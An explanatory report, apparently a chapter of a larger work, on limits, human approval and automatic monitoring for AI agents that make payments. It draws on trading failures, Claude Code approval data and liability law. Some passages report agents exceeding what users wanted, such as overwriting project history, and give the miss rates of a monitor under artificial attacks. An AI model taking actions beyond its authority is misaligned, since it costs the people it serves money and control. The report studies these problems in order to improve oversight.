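| Price limit, 9.5% from the market price | Didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
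| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Had no connection to anything that could stop orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Showed the positions growing, but with delays, no alerts and no sign of what the limits were |
| Emails that named the faulty code | 97 went out before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them |

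The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have helped. Knight needed a working cumulative limit. If its unwanted positions grew evenly, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once if it had been connected. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business, because the account held positions from other sources. But a $100 million limit would still have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate the mistake would have cost about $7 million.

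The market access rule had applied for about a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed the system involved but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

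### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how the order passed through the bank's systems.

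The order screen had one box for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders. The trader then checked the total value field. The data feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software had used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

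A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were for soft blocks, which the trader dismissed with one click, without scrolling down. A final window gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
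|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released past the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Then refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

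Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been far larger if the trader hadn't chosen a method that spread the sales over the whole day. When the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes, the bank had sold only a small part of it, but that was 24 times the intended amount.

### Hard blocks and warnings

The mistaken order triggered hard and soft blocks at the same time. The hard blocks stopped 56% of its value and the soft blocks stopped none. A single case can't show how often traders dismiss warnings, but after an incident in 2020 another trader had told the bank that this pop-up warning appeared frequently. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day may similarly get used to clicking through requests.

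However, Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, so 291 of the orders passed. A hard block on the total would have stopped them all. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the London desk had only a soft block at $100 million. On the day, the soft block produced a message, at the bottom of the list of 711, that the software couldn't work out the total because of the missing market data. A check that can't work out an amount should refuse the action.

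Eleven days later, Citigroup added the $4 billion hard block in London, which is 69 times the size of the order the trader had intended. If a trader added an extra zero to an order that size, the resulting $580 million order would pass the block and only set off warnings. Citigroup couldn't easily lower the block to $100 million, because the client trade behind the mistaken order was itself worth more than $1 billion.

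A fixed hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate action, so it can't catch mistakes smaller than that. Comparing each action with what somebody asked for can catch them, as when the manufacturer checks payments against purchase orders.

The EU's markets regulator treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. But a soft block is weak if nobody reviews who overrides it and why. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody monitored these overrides in some of its systems. The firm with the loose volume check had the same problem. According to FindKnowDo, the firm's predecessor told regulators in 2023 that it had fixed or was fixing both the volume check and the monitoring of overrides, but it hadn't done so. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA)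 LLC for alleged rule violations*, which appears to cover the same settlement, says the firm had no proper system for reviewing overrides until July 2025.

### Stopping the software

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. They also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

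British rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that immediately withdraws all unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and somebody has to realise it is needed. At Citigroup, the trader noticed a problem at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10, after several attempts. The team that normally watched for such problems was on leave. Its replacements saw the market falling and called other desks to ask why, but they didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders from their own bank. A second monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

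The automatic stops did better than the people watching. Four of them suspended $163 billion of orders. One stop was supposed to suspend trading in a share when its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold. An organisation that raises an agent's limit for a busy week could avoid this by setting an end date for the increase.

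A firm that uses a supplier's software also needs its own way to stop it. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says a trading firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. If the manufacturer rents its invoice agent, it should itself be able to cut off the agent's access to the bank. It also has to cancel any payments already queued at the bank, since these may go out even after the agent has stopped.

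### Who controls the limits and the records

A limit on a trader's losses can't work if the trader also supplies the figures used to enforce it. Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, ran up huge losses. Leeson was in charge of both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide the losses from his managers.

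The usual remedy is separation of duties, where the person who makes a transaction doesn't also record it or set the limits on it. An AI agent must also be unable to change the records that software uses to calculate its running total. Suppose the manufacturer's refund agent, which may pay out $20,000 a day, can also mark refunds as cancelled. Each paid refund that it wrongly marks as cancelled lowers the day's total, so the agent can pay out that amount again.

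Traders at Citigroup could change some of their own limits. The PRA found that in about a year they made 985 unapproved changes, 31 of them increases, to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Bank policy required approval, but the traders didn't know this and the software evidently didn't enforce it.

Other firms leave limits largely to the people who trade. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that the compliance department had no apparent role in these controls at some firms, and that at one firm the risk managers had no part in overseeing them either.

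Even an authorised change can disable a limit by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check that it already ran elsewhere. Because of a bug, this also switched off the check for duplicate orders. In May, the software began generating orders for a single share at about 600 a second, and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem, but the bank's monitoring team did not, because the alerts it relied on came from the disabled check.

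Knight's counter had failed in a similar way, after a change that nobody tested. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. For an AI agent, the equivalent test is to send a forbidden payment through the whole process after every change and confirm that it never reaches the bank.

### Whether limits have reduced errors

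These cases can't show how well limits work in general, because regulators investigate failures, while mistakes that a limit stops rarely become public. Broader reviews have found that most firms have the required controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) judged them adequate at all ten trading firms it examined, though some hadn't clearly decided who was responsible for them. ESMA's EU-wide review in 2024, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, found that most firms had controls but used them in different ways and not always robustly.

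Neither review counted mistaken orders. To isolate the effect of limits, a study would have to compare similar firms with and without them, or count errors before and after a rule took effect and adjust for other changes in the market. The Citigroup notices come closest to measuring this effect because they record how much each control stopped. But they can't show what the bank would have lost without those controls, because nobody knows how much of the $444 billion it could have sold before someone noticed the error.

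### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Trading software and AI agents can both repeat one fault thousands of times before a person reacts, as when the refund agent misread the order file. Just as Knight left unused code in its system, an organisation may leave old keys and permissions where an agent can find them, such as the second API key that the Codex session found.

But a limit is easier to apply to a share order than to most of what an agent does. Every order names a share, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, and can be checked against a market price. An email that accepts a supplier's price rise has neither a standard form nor a market price. Even a standard form may not always be enough, since in the Citigroup case one missing price disabled the warning about the total.

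Exchanges also provide an outside check on traders' orders. In 2018, an exchange refused one of Citigroup's orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million, and in 2021 an exchange spotted the duplicates. A firm that pays an invoice twice may have no such check, and a dishonest supplier has no reason to report the mistake.

Trading software follows fixed code, so a test can show fairly well how it will handle the same order tomorrow. An AI agent may handle the same invoice differently each time, but a firm can test the limits on the agent as thoroughly as a broker can test the limits on its trading software.

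The same limit can also allow a much larger loss on payments than on trades. A firm that buys the wrong shares can usually sell them again, though it may keep losing money until it does. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3% of what it sold. When an agent pays a fraudster, the firm may lose the whole amount. At Knight's rate of loss, a $1 million cap on its positions would have limited the loss to about $70,000, while a $1 million cap on payments would let a fraudster take the full $1 million.

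## Replacing human approval with automatic limits

A person who approves each payment can catch wrong ones that the firm might never recover. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, 2,000 approvals a month, at six minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost $120,000 a year. Without these approvals, the agent's mistakes and the occasional fraud cost an average of $78,000 a year, so even a reviewer who caught every one would cost more than she saved.

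Human approval also slows the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how, at firms that use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once agents run for hours or several run at once. Anthropic published the article and sells the alternative to this manual review. Reviewers also get tired, make mistakes and occasionally steal. A payment limit can't be bribed, and it works the same way on the 2,000th invoice as on the first.

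This is a strong case against requiring human approval for everything, but a weaker one against requiring it at all. The $78,000 is only an average, and a firm that couldn't survive a year with the $600,000 fraud might sensibly pay more than $78,000 to prevent it.

The firm can also choose which payments to review. In the example, the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, and the firm loses 40% of a wrong payment, or $1,000 of the average $2,500. If those rates hold for invoices of every size, a reviewer who catches every error prevents an average loss of $2 on a $2,500 invoice and $32 on a $40,000 one. At $5 a review, approval is worth its cost for invoices above $6,250. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, that threshold doubles to $12,500.

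### How often people pay the wrong amount

*Improper Payments*, published in April 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, provides one official baseline. Federal agencies estimated that they made $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, and 82% of that amount was overpayments.

| Programme | Improper payments | Share of the programme's spending |
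|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $37.4 billion | 6.1% |
| Medicare Fee-for-Service | $28.8 billion | 6.6% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $21.1 billion | 32.7% |
| Shuttered Venue Operators Grant | $10.1 billion | 68.9% |
| Unemployment insurance | $5.6 billion | 14.9% |

These figures aren't a fair benchmark for an agent that gets one payment in 500 wrong, even though its error rate is much lower. The rates are shares of dollars, not of payments. Agencies also count a payment as improper if they lack the documents to judge it, so some of the $186 billion may have gone to the right people in the right amounts. Many errors don't start with the person who releases the money. The health department partly blamed Medicaid's increase on mistakes in rechecking who was eligible, and an agent working from the same faulty eligibility record would presumably have paid as well.

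The total also does not separate theft from honest mistakes. It leaves out some risky programmes, such as a $16.5 billion welfare programme that produces no estimate, and government inspectors consider some of the other estimates unreliable. GAO adds that some payment errors probably go undetected or unreported.

The figures show that large organisations with auditors and written procedures can still make a lot of wrong payments, but not whether an AI agent would make fewer. To find out, the manufacturer would have to recheck a sample of the invoices its own clerks paid last year and judge them by the same standard as the agent's.

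### Approving by habit

The best evidence on how often people approve an agent's actions comes from Claude Code, which can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

If 99% of commands are safe, a careful reviewer should approve about 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a plan than to the fiftieth command. In accounts payable, a manager might likewise give more thought to one new supplier than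 to a hundred routine payments.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment that tested attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

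An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed six that a tester caught, so adding an inattentive person to the check would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers probably did worse than a finance manager would, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to who saw the most requests, since people who click without reading get through more of them. Anthropic commissioned the test, and it was about to switch the tested product on by default.

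Still, if the manufacturer's reviewer caught just 13.6% of errors, approval would be worth $5 only on invoices above about $46,000. The firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping known bad invoices into the queue, with the payments disabled.

### What the automatic check misses

The check that did so well is a second language model, not a fixed limit. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

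Anthropic found that an early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

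Anthropic has since improved the check, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In accounts payable, that would mean keeping human approval for changes to suppliers' bank details and dropping it for a $90 stationery bill.

### How approval fades with experience

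Many users approve fewer actions before anyone decides to remove the approval requirement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, and now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems reasonable for code, since a programmer can usually undo an edit, but it would work badly for instant payments, where the money may be gone before anyone steps in.

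Some of this change may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. People who reach 750 sessions within months are also unusually keen users.

In other settings, too, an approval rule can work very differently from how a manager believes it does. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

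Anthropic's data come from one provider and mostly concern software, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in its wider sample across customers. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions in that sample, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions this way, without access to any review that took place elsewhere.

### What else approval does

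Human approval is meant to catch errors, and it also helps keep duties separate. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent that can add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments undoes this separation, even if it never makes anything up. A firm that drops approval can keep duties separate by giving each of the three jobs its own login and having a person handle new suppliers.

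Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points to safeguards that are harder to replace. Firms give employees a lot of discretion partly because employees have professional obligations and can lose their jobs. A clerk with permission to make a payment may still decide that it looks wrong. An agent cannot lose a job, and the die-rolling experiments suggest that it is also less likely than a person to refuse a dishonest instruction.

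### What firms have gained

The most detailed study of the returns also comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure.

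Not all of this came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, and allowed for shifts that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. They also checked whether people were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but found that the typical change had become larger.

Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times.

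| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about as many changes as before, but approved roughly twice as many without a word.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, although the number per developer rose 1.4-fold because developers submitted many more changes. He and his colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held up, because counting reversals misses many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had also given its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what others could expect.

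The fall in review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed changes made with AI less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use.

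Gains in output don't necessarily show up in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

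The survey gives a reason to doubt that saving time automatically saves money, but it can't show that agents are unprofitable, because the two figures cover different groups and the profit question concerned AI in general. The manufacturer saves $120,000 on approvals only if it cuts those 2,400 hours from its wage bill or finds something equally useful for the staff to do. It also has to subtract the cost of running the agent. In He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, much faster than output.

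### How many clean trials are enough

Before it drops approval, the manufacturer can let the agent propose payments while clerks carefully check each one. If they find no errors in n payments, the true error rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

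The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound.

Eighty clean payments give an upper bound of about 3.7% on the error rate. If the refund agent then makes 50,000 payments a year, about 1,800 of them could be wrong, at a cost of about $380,000 under the $1,000 limit. This is the worst case consistent with the trial, not a forecast. The manufacturer needs about 3,000 clean payments to show that the error rate is below 0.1%, or 50 errors a year.

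An agent needs an error rate well below 0.1% to pass that test reliably. An agent that averages one error per 1,000 payments has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without an error, while one that averages one per 10,000 has a 74% chance. A longer trial can allow a few errors, as long as the firm fixes the length before the trial starts.

| Errors found | Payments needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Payments needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
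|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,800 |

The right standard depends on what an error costs. If a perfect reviewer costs $5 a payment and the average error costs $1,000, dropping approval saves money when the error rate is below 0.5%. The manufacturer could show that with 600 error-free payments, which it processes in nine days. For $40,000 invoices, where an error costs $16,000, the rate has to be below about 0.03%. Showing that takes 9,600 error-free payments of this size, probably more than the firm would see in years. Testing can therefore justify dropping approval for small payments fairly quickly, but it may never do so for the largest.

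### Clean trials that prove less than they seem to

The arithmetic assumes that the clerks notice every error. If they catch only a share d of them, the upper bound rises to 3/(dn). If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 apparently clean payments show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%. A firm whose staff approve by habit could conclude from its records that the agent hardly ever makes mistakes. The firm could estimate d by planting known errors in the trial.

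The payments also have to be independent. If the 3,000 invoices come from 50 suppliers, and the agent treats all of a supplier's invoices alike, the trial is closer to 50 tests than to 3,000. The upper bound is then about 6% of suppliers, which could include a large one.

Finally, the trial has to resemble the agent's actual work. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes testing an agent on ordinary tasks, unusual ones, out-of-date information, missing approvals and deliberate attacks. The results for each type need to be counted separately. If an agent passes 3,000 trials but only ten of them involve forged invoices, it could still accept up to 26% of forgeries. Even that bound may be too low, because a forger who fails can change the invoice and try again.

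### When old evidence stops counting

A trial predicts future errors only if the future payments come from the same process. A new model is a different process, even if it has a similar name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, responded in opposite ways to repeat charges in the payment benchmark.

A new tool can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. After an update like the one that made the refund agent misread the order file, 3,000 error-free payments under the old layout are not evidence that the agent can handle the new one. A new supplier is a smaller change because the trial still applies to other suppliers' invoices.

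Retesting is much cheaper than the first trial, because the firm already knows the right answers. The manufacturer could run the same 3,000 invoices through a new model, with payments switched off, for about $1,500 in model use. It should add recent invoices each time and withhold some of the test invoices from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions. Otherwise the agent may become tuned to the test invoices and handle others less well.

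### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari's proposal would make this automatic, so that an agent's authority shrinks when the evidence for it no longer applies and recovers when new evidence arrives. It works roughly as follows:

1. The firm sets a ceiling, the most authority the agent may ever have.
2. Software lists the evidence behind the agent's present authority, and what each piece of evidence assumes.
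3. When something changes, the software checks whether each piece is still valid and still applies to the current conditions.
4. The firm's policy converts the remaining evidence into a level of authority, never above the ceiling.
5. If that level differs from the old one, a version number goes up, and the system rechecks any action it approved under the old number before letting it take effect.

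The last step matters when actions wait in a queue. In Shajari's example, software approves a trading agent's order under version 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which starts version 42. The software then rejects the waiting order, which would have to pass again under the new limit. The limit may fall even if the agent hasn't changed, because violent market movements could make tests from a calm month irrelevant.

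The manufacturer could cap each payment at $10,000 and lower the cap to $1,000 whenever the model or the order file changes, until the agent has again passed the test on the 3,000 old invoices.

Shajari tested the scheme only in scripted scenarios, with one trading agent and a simulated broker. The software rejected out-of-date actions as intended. The tests don't show whether firms that used it would lose less money, or whether it would work for invoices.

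Raising authority automatically is riskier than lowering it. Suppose the software raises the limit whenever the agent completes 300 payments in a row without an error. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong has a 5% chance of getting through any one batch of 300 without an error, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in twenty batches. A dishonest supplier could also send honest invoices until the limit rises. A safer system would let software reduce the limit by itself but require a person to approve each increase, since increases would be rare enough for that person to review properly.

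### Whether limits make people careless

A manager who knows that payments stop at $10,000 may check the agent's work less, or give it jobs she would otherwise have kept. Taking more risks because a safeguard makes them seem less dangerous is known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later work has disputed how large this effect is. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and they saw no clear sign that drivers took more risks.

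If managers behave like those drivers, limits on agents are still worth having, because only a large increase in payments would undo the benefit. But managers may have less reason than drivers to hold back, because they are risking their employer's money rather than their own safety.

Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people stop watching a system because it usually works. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that missing a rare failure doesn't prove complacency, because a sensible person checks a reliable system only occasionally and will sometimes miss a fault. By this standard, the manufacturer's manager isn't complacent if she skips $200 invoices, on which a $5 review costs more than it saves, but she is if she also approves a $60,000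 invoice without checking it.

The evidence on AI agents fits both ideas but doesn't settle either. Claude Code's users give it more freedom as they gain experience, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Neither result shows what people would have done without a safeguard. To find out, a firm could put the same hard cap on every team's agent, tell only half the managers about it, and compare how much each group delegates and how closely it checks the results. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

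Until somebody does, the manufacturer can keep the agent's workload fixed for a few months after it introduces a limit. Then, before it gives the agent more work, it can see whether staff open fewer of the agent's payments or start asking for a higher limit.

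## Who pays for the losses that limits miss

When a loss gets past every limit, the organisation whose agent caused it has to pay first, because nobody can sue the agent, which owns nothing. The organisation can then try to recover some of the money from the seller, the company that supplied the agent, or an insurer.

### Contracts that no person has read

In the US, an order can bind a firm even if none of its employees knew about it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers this. Under the Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two firms' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. Software can also form a contract with a person, such as a supplier's sales manager.

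The drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They reasoned that a firm shows its intention to make contracts by programming and using the software. If a firm chose to let a language model write to suppliers, the objection that it never intended a particular promise the model made looks weak. Ordinary contract law, not Section 14, determines whether a given email accepted an offer, and on what terms.

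The act gives more protection to people who make mistakes than to firms whose software makes them. Someone who mistakenly orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100 from a firm's agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The buyer must report the mistake promptly, return the boxes if asked, and not have benefited from them. If the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 boxes by mistake, the manufacturer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which mostly helps when the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong.

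When both sides use software, a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts. In 2020, in Quoine v B2C2, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew, and found that he hadn't expected to profit from other traders' mistakes. This test suits fixed code but is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the model's reply.

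### A limit that the supplier can't see

Suppose the invoice agent accepts a supplier's 6% price rise by email, although the manufacturer's rules forbid it. The manufacturer can prove the rule existed, but the supplier never saw it.

If a clerk had sent the email, an American or English court would ask whether the clerk had apparent authority, meaning that the manufacturer's own conduct had led the supplier to reasonably believe the clerk could agree prices. If so, the contract would bind the manufacturer, whatever it had privately told the clerk. A firm that lets an AI agent negotiate from an official address, and has honoured the agent's earlier promises, would probably be bound too.

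The comparison with a clerk isn't exact, because US agency law generally treats software as a tool, not a legal agent. A court might therefore treat the email as the manufacturer's own, which would make a hidden limit even less useful as a defence. Legal systems also differ in how far they protect an outsider who trusted appearances, and the question is largely untested for AI agents.

The manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in its contracts and purchase orders that only the purchasing director can agree to a price change. A supplier who had read that could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's email. The manufacturer should keep its payment threshold secret, though, so that a dishonest supplier can't bill just below it.

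### What an agent tells customers

A firm may also have to pay for a false statement that never became part of a contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a chatbot's reply on Air Canada's website that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

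The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

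The decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics. The decision also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy, so the tribunal didn't have to interpret them.

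The sum was small because only one customer complained. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 5,000 customers who each lost as much, the damages would total about C$3.25 million, and no payment limit would have applied to the conversations.

### Recovering money from the seller or the vendor

A card dispute does little to help a firm whose own agent made the mistake, as with the wrongly ordered bearings. US law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had apparent authority to use the card. A firm that gave its agent the card will struggle to argue that the agent lacked that authority. Many bank transfers and stablecoin payments carry no comparable right.

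The manufacturer may instead have a claim against the vendor that supplied the agent. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the manufacturer rents its agents for $60,000 a year under such a contract, it could recover at most $60,000 for a loss, even if the vendor accepts that its software was entirely to blame.

| What went wrong | Loss | Vendor pays | Manufacturer bears |
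|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong payment | $9,000 | $9,000 | Nothing |
| Two days of false invoices | $600,000 | $60,000 | $540,000 (90%) |
| 5,000 wrong refunds of $1,000 | $5,000,000 | $60,000 | $4,940,000 (99%) |

The vendor pays min(L, V), where L is the loss and V is its liability limit. This works like a per-transaction limit, except that it protects the vendor, and the manufacturer bears any loss above V. The vendor also has little financial reason to take more care to prevent a $5 million loss than a $60,000 one. In practice, the manufacturer would often recover less than the table shows, because the vendor may have promised little about accuracy or may blame the manufacturer's settings.

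The manufacturer could negotiate a liability limit of ten times the annual fee. That would cover the false invoices, but the manufacturer would still bear 88% of the $5 million loss. Its own daily limit on refunds would protect it better by capping the loss from a three-day fault at $60,000, which even the original contract would cover.

An opinion article in Observer argues that the biggest users of AI should agree on common contract terms, including independent test results, access to evidence after an incident and the right to suspend the software while the vendor fixes a problem. Access to evidence could be especially valuable, because without it a customer may be unable to show that the vendor was at fault.

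### What ordinary insurance leaves out

Some existing insurance policies may cover losses that an agent causes. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance might pay for business lost when an AI system fails. For wrong payments, coverage depends largely on the policy's wording. A policy that covers payments an employee was tricked into making may not cover a payment that an agent made.

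Insurers have also started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. The other two remove cover for only some of these harms.

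The definition of generative AI in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code, so it clearly includes the model behind an invoice agent. But these exclusions shouldn't change who bears the loss from a wrong payment, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people and wouldn't normally have covered that loss. The exclusions would matter if the agent wrongly told other suppliers that one of them was a fraudster, or ordered the wrong part for a machine that then injured a visitor.

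The insurer Berkley has a much wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. It rules out claims over almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. A Verisk vice-president who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and there was still no leading court case on what they mean.

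### Policies written for AI

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Armilla and Chaucer, an underwriter at Lloyd's of London, offer a policy that pays legal costs and liabilities. It covers risks including algorithmic errors, invented answers and models that become less accurate over time (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). Armilla also offers a performance guarantee for companies that sell AI, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. The startup Klaimee advertises cover for agents that take unauthorised actions with financial consequences.

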